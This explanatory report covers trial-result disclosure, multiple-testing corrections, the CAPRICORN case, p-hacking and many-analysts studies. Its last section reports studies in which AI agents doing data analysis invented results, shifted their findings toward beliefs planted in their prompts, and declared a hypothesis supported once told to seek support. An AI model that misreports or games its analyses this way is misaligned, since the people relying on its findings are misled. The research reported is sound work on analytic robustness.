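On 30 March 2026 FDA sent automated emails to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking for voluntary compliance on more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. FDA told the magazine *Undark* that the emails avoided the case-by-case review that formal action requires. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to be reported in response, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, feared that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".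 In October FDA sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Sponsors comply better when FDA asks for a specific study. They completed the studies required or agreed at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results, according to *Study*, a July 2026 report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) on research in *JAMA Network Open*. In those cases FDA has a list of the studies it expects, and the company has an approved drug to protect. Neither is true for a university that has abandoned a small trial.

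## Controlling error when many tests inform one decision

A registry entry can show that a trial measured ten outcomes, but if the treatment beats placebo on only one of them, the entry cannot show whether that effect is real or a false positive, which ten tests will often produce. Statisticians can calculate this risk in advance and offset it with stricter thresholds, but only if they know how many tests there will be and which results will count as success.

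### How false positives accumulate

Statisticians write the significance threshold as α, which is normally 0.05. If a treatment does nothing for an outcome, the test of that outcome gives a false positive with probability α and correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − α. Suppose a trial tests k independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. The probability that every test correctly finds nothing is (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times. The family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among the k tests, is therefore

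1 − (1 − α)^k

When independent tests are each run at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23 with five tests and 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64 with 20. A company that tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes will more often than not find at least one on which the drug appears to have an effect.

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives lower figures because it counts only false positives that favour the drug. Half of all false positives make a useless drug look harmful, so the chance of falsely finding a benefit is 2.5% for one test, about 5% for two, 7% for three and 22% for ten.

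Real outcomes are rarely independent. Two depression scales largely measure the same thing, so a patient group that does well by chance on one will probably do well on the other, and the second test adds less risk of a false positive than the formula for independent tests implies. However, this overlap does not change the average number of false positives. In Study 329 the company made 112 comparisons, so if neither drug had any effect, it could have expected between five and six significant results (112 × 0.05).

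The family-wise rate treats even one false positive among 1,000 tests as a failure, which is too strict for some purposes. A geneticist who screens 1,000 genes for a link to a disease can tolerate some false leads because she will check the candidates in a second study. She may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If 100 of the genes are linked to the disease and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real link, testing at 0.05 yields, on average, 80 real findings and 900 × 0.05 = 45 false ones. The false discovery rate is then about 45 / 125, or 36%, while the family-wise rate is almost 100%.

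In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a way to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. The researcher ranks the p-values of k tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/k, the second with 2α/k, and so on. She then treats the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and every smaller one, as significant. If no effects are real, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive. When some effects are real, controlling the false discovery rate allows more false positives as the number of true findings grows. The FDA uses the family-wise rate because a single false positive may get an ineffective drug approved.

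### Dividing the risk among outcomes

Suppose a trial tests four outcomes and its sponsor will claim an effect on each one that is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.012 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.003 for C and 0.021 for D. Without correction, A, C and D are significant at 0.05, but the family-wise error rate for four independent tests is 19%.

The Bonferroni method divides α by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. A and C pass, but D does not. The method works because the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05, however the outcomes are related. Statisticians can also divide α unequally, for example 0.02 for the most important outcome and 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005 for the others, if they fix the shares in advance.

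Holm's procedure starts at the Bonferroni threshold and raises it after each success. C has the smallest p-value, which passes at 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. A then passes at 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 and D at 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. B fails at 0.05, so the sponsor can claim A, C and D.

The relaxed thresholds still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose the drug has no effect on two of the four outcomes. Until one of those two passes, at least two outcomes remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05 / 2. A false claim therefore requires at least one of their two p-values to fall below 0.025 by chance, which has a probability of at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of unaffected outcomes.

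Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. B fails at 0.05, D passes at 0.025, and every outcome with a smaller p-value than D also passes. Holm's procedure gives the same result in this example, but the two can differ. If a trial has two outcomes with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, neither passes under Holm's procedure because 0.03 is above 0.025, while both pass under Hochberg's because 0.04 is below 0.05. Hochberg's procedure is more sensitive, but it can exceed the intended error rate when the outcomes are negatively correlated, whereas Holm's is valid however they are related.

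In fixed-sequence testing, the statistician tests the outcomes in a set order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. With the order A, B, C, D, the sponsor can claim only A because B fails. C does not count even though it has the strongest result of the four.

| Outcome (p-value) | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.012) | Passes at 0.0125 | Passes at 0.0167 | Passes at 0.05 |
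| B (0.06) | Fails at 0.0125 | Fails at 0.05 | Fails at 0.05 |
| C (0.003) | Passes at 0.0125 | Passes at 0.0125 | Not tested |
| D (0.021) | Fails at 0.0125 | Passes at 0.025 | Not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction, but only if the order was chosen before anyone saw the data. It works because the first outcome that the drug does not affect gets a single test at 0.05, and a false claim about any later outcome requires a false positive on that test. A statistician who saw the p-values first would choose the order C, A, D, B and claim three outcomes. Ranking outcomes by their p-values always leads to a claim for every outcome with a p-value below 0.05, which is the same as making no correction, so the error rate goes back up to 19%.

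Continuing to test after an outcome fails to reach significance has the same effect. The PLATO trial compared two anti-clotting drugs, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies). Its plan listed the outcomes in a fixed order, with death from any cause seventh. According to *What usage and what hierarchical order for secondary endpoints?* (2024), the investigators kept testing after an earlier outcome had failed, and the trial's publication highlighted the lower death rate on ticagrelor (4.5%, against 5.9% on clopidogrel). The p-value was below 0.001, so the difference may well be real, but by then the plan no longer controlled the risk of error.

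Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of outcomes. Suppose A and B are primary outcomes and C and D are secondary. In serial gatekeeping, the statistician tests C and D only if both A and B pass at 0.05. In parallel gatekeeping, one primary success is enough. The statistician tests A and B at 0.025 each, and if only A passes, its 0.025 moves to the secondary group. Using Holm's procedure within that group, she compares the smaller of the two p-values with 0.0125 and, if it passes, the larger with 0.025. FDA notes that sponsors may prefer the Bonferroni method for the primary outcomes, although it is less sensitive than Holm's, because it leaves more α for the secondary ones.

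The graphical method lets a sponsor draw such rules as a diagram. Each outcome starts with a share of α, and arrows show where the share goes if the outcome passes. Suppose A starts with 0.04 and B with 0.01, and if A passes, half its share goes to B and half to C. A passes, so B now has 0.03 and C has 0.02. B fails and C passes, so C's 0.02 goes to D, which narrowly fails with a p-value of 0.021. Holm's procedure and the fixed sequence are special cases. In a fixed sequence, the first outcome starts with all of α, and all of it moves to the next outcome after each success.

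When outcomes are strongly correlated, statisticians can also use resampling. For instance, they may reshuffle the treatment labels thousands of times to see how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance. This makes the analysis more sensitive but usually requires a large trial. FDA does not recommend one method over the others in most cases. It asks sponsors to choose the most sensitive one that suits the trial and to name it in the plan.

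### When every test must succeed

Sometimes a treatment counts as effective only if it succeeds on all of several outcomes, which FDA calls co-primary endpoints. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light, within two hours. Makers of combination vaccines usually have to show an effect against each disease the vaccine targets.

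False positives do not accumulate when a drug must show a significant effect on every outcome. If a drug does nothing for either of two independent outcomes, the chance that both tests come out significant is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Some have therefore suggested letting sponsors use a looser threshold for each test, such as 0.06 or 0.07. FDA rejects this because a drug may work on only one of the outcomes. A migraine drug that reliably relieves pain but does nothing for nausea will pass the pain test almost every time. The risk of wrongly concluding that it works on both is then the risk of a false positive on nausea, which would rise from 5% to 7% with a threshold of 0.07.

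When a trial must succeed on every one of its co-primary endpoints, the risk of a false failure grows with each endpoint added. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size, and sponsors often aim for 80%. If a drug works on two independent outcomes and each test has 80% power, both tests succeed only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the trial fails 36% of the time. With five such outcomes, it would fail about two-thirds of the time. Raising the power of each of two tests to 90% brings the chance that both succeed back to 81%, but requires about a third more patients. The loss of power is smaller if the outcomes are closely related. The FDA advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

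A composite outcome avoids both problems by combining several events into one test. A heart trial, for example, may count whichever happens first in each patient, a heart attack, a stroke or death. This also gives the trial more events and hence more power. But the result can be hard to interpret, because the events may differ greatly in importance. In RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan in diabetic kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage, while 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug could do well on such a composite mainly by preventing the least serious event. FDA therefore wants to see results for each component. A sponsor who wants to claim an effect on death alone has to include death as a separate outcome in the testing plan.

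### CAPRICORN

The CAPRICORN trial of carvedilol shows how much can depend on how investigators divide α. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The investigators randomised 1,959 patients who had recently had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping poorly, and followed them for 15 months on average.

The protocol's primary outcome was death from any cause. The trial's data monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than the investigators had predicted, so the trial could not reach its planned size and power. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, the steering committee then added a composite of death or hospital admission for cardiovascular problems. It assigned an α of 0.045 to the composite and left 0.005 for death alone.

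The table takes its counts from the abstract of the trial report, *Effect of carvedilol on outcome after myocardial infarction* (2001), and its exact p-values from the American College of Cardiology's *CArvedilol Post-infaRct survIval COntRolled evaluatioN* (2010). A hazard ratio of 0.77 means that patients on carvedilol died at a 23% lower rate than patients on placebo.

| Outcome | Carvedilol (975 patients) | Placebo (984 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | p | Threshold |
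|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 0.92 (0.80–1.07) | 0.296 | 0.045 |
| Death | 116 (12%) | 151 (15%) | 0.77 (0.60–0.98) | 0.031 | 0.005 |

Both outcomes missed their thresholds, so the trial failed. It would have succeeded at 0.05 under the original plan, with death as the only primary outcome, or under a fixed sequence that tested death first. It would still have failed under an equal split, because the p-value for death, 0.031, is above 0.025.

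The steering committee's choice was understandable, because the composite produced 707 events against 267 deaths, and more events normally mean more power. But carvedilol had little effect on admissions, so the extra events diluted the difference in deaths. Coats (2001), in *CAPRICORN*, attributed this to the many admissions for non-specific chest pain. He called the 0.005 threshold "punitive and unachievable" and predicted that carvedilol would probably not get a licence for these patients in Europe or the United States.

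The change does not look like an attempt to favour the drug. The committee said it acted because of the overall death rate, which does not show which group was doing better, and anyone who knew the results by group would hardly have left death with only a tenth of α. The published abstract names the composite as the primary outcome and reports that it showed no difference, but it gives p = 0.03 for death, omits the 0.005 threshold, and concludes that carvedilol reduced mortality.

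Coats was wrong about the United States. GlaxoSmithKline, which sold carvedilol as Coreg, applied to market it for reducing deaths and further heart attacks in these patients, and FDA's advisory committee considered the application on 7 January 2003 (meeting announced in Federal Register, 2002). The committee voted that other carvedilol studies and experience with other beta-blockers supported the use, and FDA approved the drug on 27 March for reducing cardiovascular deaths, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*. The new label cited the 23% reduction in deaths without mentioning the missed threshold, which Pink Sheet gives as 0.004. The 2023 label still reports the result with p = 0.03, and adds that a second outcome, death or hospitalisation for any reason, did not improve significantly. The trial report describes the hospitalisations in that outcome as cardiovascular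 only.

The FDA's approval is defensible because it did not rest on CAPRICORN alone. If several other beta-blockers already prevent deaths after a heart attack, a p-value of 0.031 for one more is easier to believe than the same p-value for a new type of drug. The label is harder to defend because doctors who read it cannot tell that the trial failed under its own analysis plan.

### What regulators ask for now

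Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, secondary outcomes can support further claims, such as longer survival for a cancer drug shown to delay tumour growth, but only after success on the primary outcomes. Sponsors have to control the family-wise error rate across primary and secondary outcomes together. Exploratory outcomes need no correction because sponsors generally may not base conclusions on them. The agency advises sponsors to keep the secondary list short, since each added outcome either tightens the significance thresholds or pushes an important outcome further down the testing order.

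As under E9, the sponsor should finalise the plan before unblinding. FDA wrote in a draft of the guidance, quoted by RAPS, that companies with failed trials often used to adjust the outcomes or analyses afterwards, usually with plausible explanations, and that some people call this "data-dredging". The final version still leaves room for judgement because FDA weighs factors other than hypothesis tests, including clinical relevance and relevant external information. An approval like carvedilol's would therefore still be possible.

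EMA issued its first paper on multiplicity, the problem of running many tests, in 2002. EMA and FDA agree on the main points. Sponsors need no correction when every primary outcome must succeed, but they do when success on any one of several is enough, and they cannot make a confirmatory claim about an outcome ranked below one that failed. EMA called for a new guideline in 2012 (Gaffney, 2012, *EMA Proposes Changes to Existing Clinical Trial Guideline on Multiplicity Issues*), and the industry association EFPIA commented on a draft in June 2017. The subjects on EMA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* page include subgroups and responder analyses, which compare how many patients improved by a set amount. FDA's guidance covers only multiple outcomes, though the agency notes that the same methods generally apply to several doses, time points or subgroups.

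### Whether to adjust at all

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think routine adjustment is a mistake because it makes the evidence for one claim depend on what else the investigators happened to measure. In the worked example, D's p-value of 0.021 is significant if D is the trial's only outcome but not under Bonferroni if it is one of four, although the patients' results on D are identical.

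The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that adjusting for multiple tests protects against a possibility few scientists take seriously, that chance explains every association in the data. Adjusting also causes researchers to miss real effects. He preferred to report each result without adjustment and accept that some will prove wrong when others follow them up.

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues more narrowly that the need to adjust depends on what the researcher claims. Researchers should adjust if they will declare success when any of several tests is significant, but not if they require all of them to be significant. A researcher who tests a drug's effect on one outcome, and draws a conclusion only about that outcome, has a 5% risk of error on that conclusion however many other outcomes she tests. In his view she has no reason to adjust, because she is making no claim about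 the outcomes as a set.

A drug trial with several primary outcomes, any one of which could win approval, falls under the rule that Rubin accepts. He and FDA disagree about secondary outcomes. For a patient who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes, the relevant figure is the 5% risk of error on that claim, however many other claims are on the label. FDA is concerned with the whole label, because a company that can make ten separate claims has ten chances to advertise a benefit that does not exist.

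Both arguments against adjustment also assume that readers see all the results. Rubin's 5% applies to a claim about D that the researcher would have reported whatever the result. If she tests 20 outcomes and reports only the best, a useless drug has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Rothman's readers can discount a lone positive result if they also see the 19 negative ones, but readers of the 2001 article on Study 329 saw eight of 28 variables. Formal adjustment doesn't solve this problem either, because nobody can correct for tests they don't know about or for undisclosed choices within a single test.

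The earlier trials of carvedilol in heart failure are a practical example of the dispute. Four American trials enrolled 1,094 patients, and 31 of the 398 on placebo died (7.8%), against 22 of the 696 on carvedilol (3.2%, p < 0.001). But death was not a planned outcome in any of the four, and the three trials that had exercise tolerance as their primary outcome failed on that outcome. FDA's first advisory committee voted against approval, according to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*. The biostatistician Lemuel Moyé defended that decision, arguing that a trial has a fixed allowance for false positives and that these trials had used it up on exercise tolerance.

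Moyé could point to two other heart drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, whose early trials also showed large, unplanned reductions in deaths that larger trials did not confirm. A second committee, with more clinicians, recommended approving carvedilol in 1997. COPERNICUS, a trial of 2,289 patients with severe heart failure and death as its primary outcome, later confirmed the benefit, finding a 35% reduction in deaths. The early trials had suggested 65%, although in patients with milder disease. Three drugs are too few to show how often unplanned findings like these are real. A p-value below 0.001 would survive a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, so the number of outcomes alone cannot explain the doubts about carvedilol. The difficulty was that nobody could say how many other unplanned findings would have seemed just as important if they had appeared instead.

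A commenter on the Sensible Medicine article rejected Moyé's reasoning, arguing that if detectives drop their first suspect and arrest a second, nobody discounts the second suspect's fingerprints because there was an earlier one. That is right if the detectives had independent reasons to suspect the second person, but not if they found that person by searching a million prints for a partial match that one person in 10,000 would show by chance. Such a search would also match about 100 innocent people.

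The same reader proposed a Bayesian alternative. Before the trial, the investigators would state how plausible they consider various effects on each outcome, and afterwards they would update each estimate using only that outcome's data. Scepticism about a surprising result would come from its low initial plausibility rather than from the number of tests. Another commenter showed the need for such scepticism by imagining a trial of two placebos, one blue and one red, with about the same death rates as in the carvedilol trials, and asking whether doctors should start prescribing the red one. The investigators still have to fix their assumptions before they see the data, since someone who already knows the death rates can choose a starting estimate that fits them. FDA permits Bayesian analyses but asks sponsors to discuss them with the agency early.

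## How much results vary with the analyst

A statistician can correct a significance threshold for ten listed outcomes, but not for unrecorded choices, such as which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data. Three psychologists analysed random numbers to find out how much harm such choices can do.

### Simulated p-hacking

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, drawing every score at random from the same distribution. Each experiment began with 20 participants per group. They analysed the data as a flexible researcher might and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05, simulating each situation 15,000 times. Without flexibility, the rate would have been 5%.

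| Choice left open | What the simulated researcher could do | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Test either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Test after 20 participants per group and, if that fails, again after 10 more | 7.7% |
| Covariate | Ignore gender, adjust for it, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions, then compare any two or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
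| Outcome and sample size | Both of the above | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and covariate | All three | 30.9% |
| All four | Everything above | 60.7% |

If four chances of error of these sizes were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 36%. The combined rate is much higher because a researcher can analyse one experiment in 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 ways, using three versions of the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions. Even at a threshold of 0.01, the rate was 21.5%.

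The psychologists also ran an experiment with real people. Students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger on average (p = 0.040). The song could not have made them younger, but every number in the report was true. The first version of the report left out how the psychologists had reached this result. They had adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of 11 other things they had asked about, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. They had also dropped a third group, which heard a children's song, and had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop.

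The 61% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility every time, on treatments that never work, but it is often misread as an estimate of how many published findings are false. *False False Positive Psychology (2021)*, a blog post, fairly objects that using all four is massive p-hacking rather than a little. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted that they had at some point looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, which is much less than using every kind of flexibility in every study.

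### Forking paths

The simulated researcher tries many analyses and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem, if different data would have led her to run a different one. They think this is common, and that these researchers sincerely deny p-hacking because they never tried anything else.

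In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, she can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Suppose there is no effect in either sex, and she has equal numbers of men and women with similarly spread scores. She sees from the averages that the gap is wider among men, and tests only the men. She would have tested the women if their gap had been wider, so she gets a significant result whenever a test of either sex would have produced one. Her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, although she has run only one test.

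Gelman and Loken cite a 2013 paper that linked men's arm circumference to their views on economic redistribution. Among the American participants, the central result was not significant on the scale used in Denmark, but it became significant after the researchers removed two questions whose answers correlated poorly with the rest. Dropping unreliable questions is ordinary practice, and the researchers disclosed it in their supplementary material. But nobody can know whether they would have dropped the same questions if the full scale had produced a significant result.

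A preregistered plan settles in advance which analysis to run. But Gelman wrote in a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, that running just one preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. Researchers can also run all the reasonable analyses and publish all the results.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Sara Steegen and colleagues named this approach multiverse analysis in 2016. The researcher lists every decision between the raw data and the result, along with the defensible options for each, and runs every combination. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson later developed a version called specification curve analysis. Each combination, which they call a specification, must be theoretically justified, statistically valid and not a duplicate of another (Gao and Xiao, 2026, *When AI Analysts Disagree*).

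A hypothetical experiment randomly assigns pupils to tutoring or no tutoring. The researchers could measure the effect on maths scores or on the average of maths and reading, keep every pupil or drop those with extreme scores, and compare raw scores or adjust for last year's. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. Dropping pupils who stopped going to their tutor is excluded because it fails the validity condition, for the same reason that a drug trial cannot drop patients whom the drug made sick.

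| Outcome | Pupils | Adjusted for last year | Effect in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both subjects | Extremes dropped | Yes | −0.2 | 0.84 |
| Both subjects | Extremes dropped | No | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Both subjects | All | Yes | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Both subjects | All | No | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| Maths | Extremes dropped | Yes | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Maths | Extremes dropped | No | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Maths | All | Yes | 2.1 | 0.04 |
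| Maths | All | No | 2.4 | 0.11 |

A specification curve plots these effects from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which options produced each one. Here seven of the eight effects are positive, one is significant, and the median is 1.35 points. The choice of school subjects affects the result most. The four maths analyses average 1.95 points and the four that use both subjects average 0.55, whereas adjusting for last year's scores changes the average by only 0.35. A reader would first have to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whether the tutoring was supposed to improve maths or schoolwork in general.

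The eight results come from the same pupils, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. To test the curve as a whole, the researchers can repeatedly shuffle the tutoring labels, rerun all eight analyses each time, and count how often the median is at least as far from zero as 1.35.

### Many teams, one dataset

A multiverse contains only the options that its designer thought of. Many-analysts studies instead leave the choices to independent teams.

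Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the best-known example of results varying with the analyst in 2018. They asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026), where 1 means no difference and 2.93 means nearly three times the odds of a red card. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). Two years later, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave one brain-imaging dataset to 70 teams, who also reached conflicting conclusions.

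In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors the organisers had identified accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

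Political bias is an obvious possible reason for analysts to reach different results. Breznau's team found no strong link between the analysts' prior beliefs and their results. However, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that a later analysis of the 42 teams with a stated position on immigration did find a pattern. Teams that supported immigration tended to report positive effects of immigration on welfare support, and teams that opposed it tended to report negative ones. So whether the analysts' beliefs appear linked to their results in this study also depends on the analysis.

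Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) recruited 164 finance teams, 343 researchers in all, to test six hypotheses about market quality on the same trading data. They called the variation in estimates from one team to another the nonstandard error. Gao and Xiao report that it was of the same order of magnitude as the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. If the two errors were equal and independent, the total uncertainty would be about 1.4 (√2) times the standard error.

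These studies may exaggerate the problem, because organisers who want to show that analysts disagree have an incentive to choose a question likely to divide them.

### One hundred published studies

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of collaborators drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics and political science to psychology and education. They selected one claim from each study and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the original article and data. The 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

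Each analyst analysed the data in whatever way seemed best and said whether the data supported the claim. Each also produced one statistic for the organisers to compare with the original. For this statistic, analysts followed a few instructions, such as which measurement to use, but chose their own statistical method. Where possible, the organisers converted these statistics into Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. They had decided in advance to count a result as the same if it fell within 0.05 of the original d.

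| Test of agreement with the original | Reanalyses that agreed | Studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 34% of 396 | 5 of 95 |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 57% of 396 | 22 of 95 |
| Same conclusion | 74% of 504 | 34 of 100 |

By coincidence, 34% is both the share of reanalyses with nearly the same effect size and the share of claims that every analyst upheld.

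The 0.05 tolerance is strict. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, it allows a difference of three-quarters of a point, which hardly anyone would care about. The wider tolerance allows three points, and more than 40% of the reanalyses fell outside even that. The conclusions held up better. Only 2% of reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction, while 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and in 80 of the 100 studies more than half the analysts upheld the claim. Analysts disagreed mostly about whether the evidence was strong enough. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of upholding the claim, all five analysts would uphold about 22 claims in 100 (0.74⁵). They upheld 34, which suggests that some claims are much sturdier than others.

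The reanalyses tended to find smaller effects than the original articles, with a mean d of 0.49 against 0.73 and a median of 0.35 against 0.43. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the analysts towards small ones, or both. Publication bias could add to the gap even if every author was scrupulous, because each claim in the sample rested on a statistically significant result.

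Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies. This is expected, because random assignment leaves researchers with fewer decisions about what to adjust for. Clinical trial results should therefore depend less on the analyst than survey results do, though results from the experiments still varied a good deal.

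The sample probably makes the literature look better than it is, because the organisers left out studies whose data they could not get and those whose original result they had tried and failed to reproduce. The analysts had also read the original article, which may have led them to make similar choices, although some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts are too few to show the full range of reasonable results for any one study. Aczel said in the Max Planck Institute's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026) that the findings do not call the credibility of earlier research into question. He is concerned about the unwarranted confidence that comes from presenting a single analysis.

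### AI agents as the analysts

Recruiting hundreds of researchers takes years, so several groups have instead used AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own. Each analysis costs a few dollars or less.

Results also vary when AI models do the analysis. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three datasets, including Silberzahn's. They specified the exact quantity to estimate, which human teams usually have to work out for themselves. A second AI system audited each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. Among the remaining runs, estimates for a question about television news and political views still ranged from negative to positive. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports different results even from repeated runs of one model with identical settings.

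When the analyst is software, researchers can change one thing about it and hold everything else constant. Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, while telling it to look for support had a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that openly encouraged p-hacking. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

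Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief can change the results that agents report. They told agents to analyse Breznau's data rigorously, but gave some a short statement of support for immigration and others a statement of opposition. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao's team had scrambled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed each of 40 reports from the wider experiment. For 31 of the reports, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

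*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and got a different result. Giving agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. The two studies used different models and set different tasks. Alizadeh's agents had less room to select because they submitted many results, an average of 53 per run for Anthropic's Claude Code and 18 for OpenAI's Codex, whereas Miao's had to choose one out of 100.

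Alizadeh's team then instructed the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent had dropped the rule for deciding from a set of estimates whether the hypothesis was supported. An analysis plan that fixes every calculation but not that rule would allow the same change in conclusions.

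Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) also used an agent to reanalyse published work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, they could compare their model with Aczel's human analysts on 82 studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of the studies, compared with 83% for the humans, and came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 40%, compared with 28%. This doesn't show that the model was the better analyst. It had been told to test the claim using the paper, while many of the humans were following their own judgement, so it may have stayed closer to the original analysis.

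Gao and Xiao used a system of agents to reanalyze ten papers from a management journal. For each paper, one agent listed the possible analysis choices and another ruled on which were valid before anyone had an estimate. The system then ran 1,755 specifications. A specification passed if the effect had the published direction and was significant under a test the second agent had chosen. The direction usually held, but for most of the papers' main results fewer than a third of the specifications passed, and for two papers none did. Five of the ten papers claimed that a result was robust when their own data did not support the claim. The pass rates depend heavily on the second agent's choice of test, which was often stricter than the paper's own, and only five of the papers were drawn at random.

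Results may vary less with the analyst in medicine than in other fields. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the results of a set of medical papers held up well under the alternative analyses that its AI agents tried.

### Vague questions, weak analysts and bad options

Some of this variation comes from vague questions. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents whether trading volume in a large American fund had grown between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of nearly 5%. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance. An estimand would have separated these two questions. Models from two companies agreed almost exactly on a less ambiguous measure, the gap between buying and selling prices.

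Vagueness cannot explain all the variation. Estimates still varied widely when Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, and Aczel's team had excluded claims too ambiguous to match with a single test. But when Bertran's team gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This is encouraging for detailed analysis plans, although it is one method on one dataset.

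The evidence that poor analysts cause the disagreement is weak, though some of the discrepancies are surely mistakes. In Aczel's project, analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results, and reviewers' ratings of the analyses did not explain the differences either. Menkveld's team likewise found that quality ratings did not account for the spread. These checks are limited, because most of Aczel's analysts rated themselves highly and the reviewers read descriptions of the analyses without checking the code.

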